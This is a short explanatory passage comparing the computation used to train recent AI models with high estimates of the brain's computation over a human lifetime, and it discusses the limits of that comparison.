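Training today's AI models takes much less computation than the highest brain estimate implies for a human life. At 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, a brain would perform 2 × 10³⁰ operations in a billion seconds, or about 32 years. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10²⁶ operations. That is less than 1/20,000 of the brain's total. This is evidence that these models' skills don't require anything close to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, but it doesn't show how much arithmetic imitating a neuron takes, because the models don't imitate neurons. Training and a human life also aren't closely comparable, since the models learn from far more text than anyone could read, while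 a brain starts with structure shaped by evolution. The comparison is also too coarse to choose among the lower estimates, since 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s give totals of 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations over the same period.
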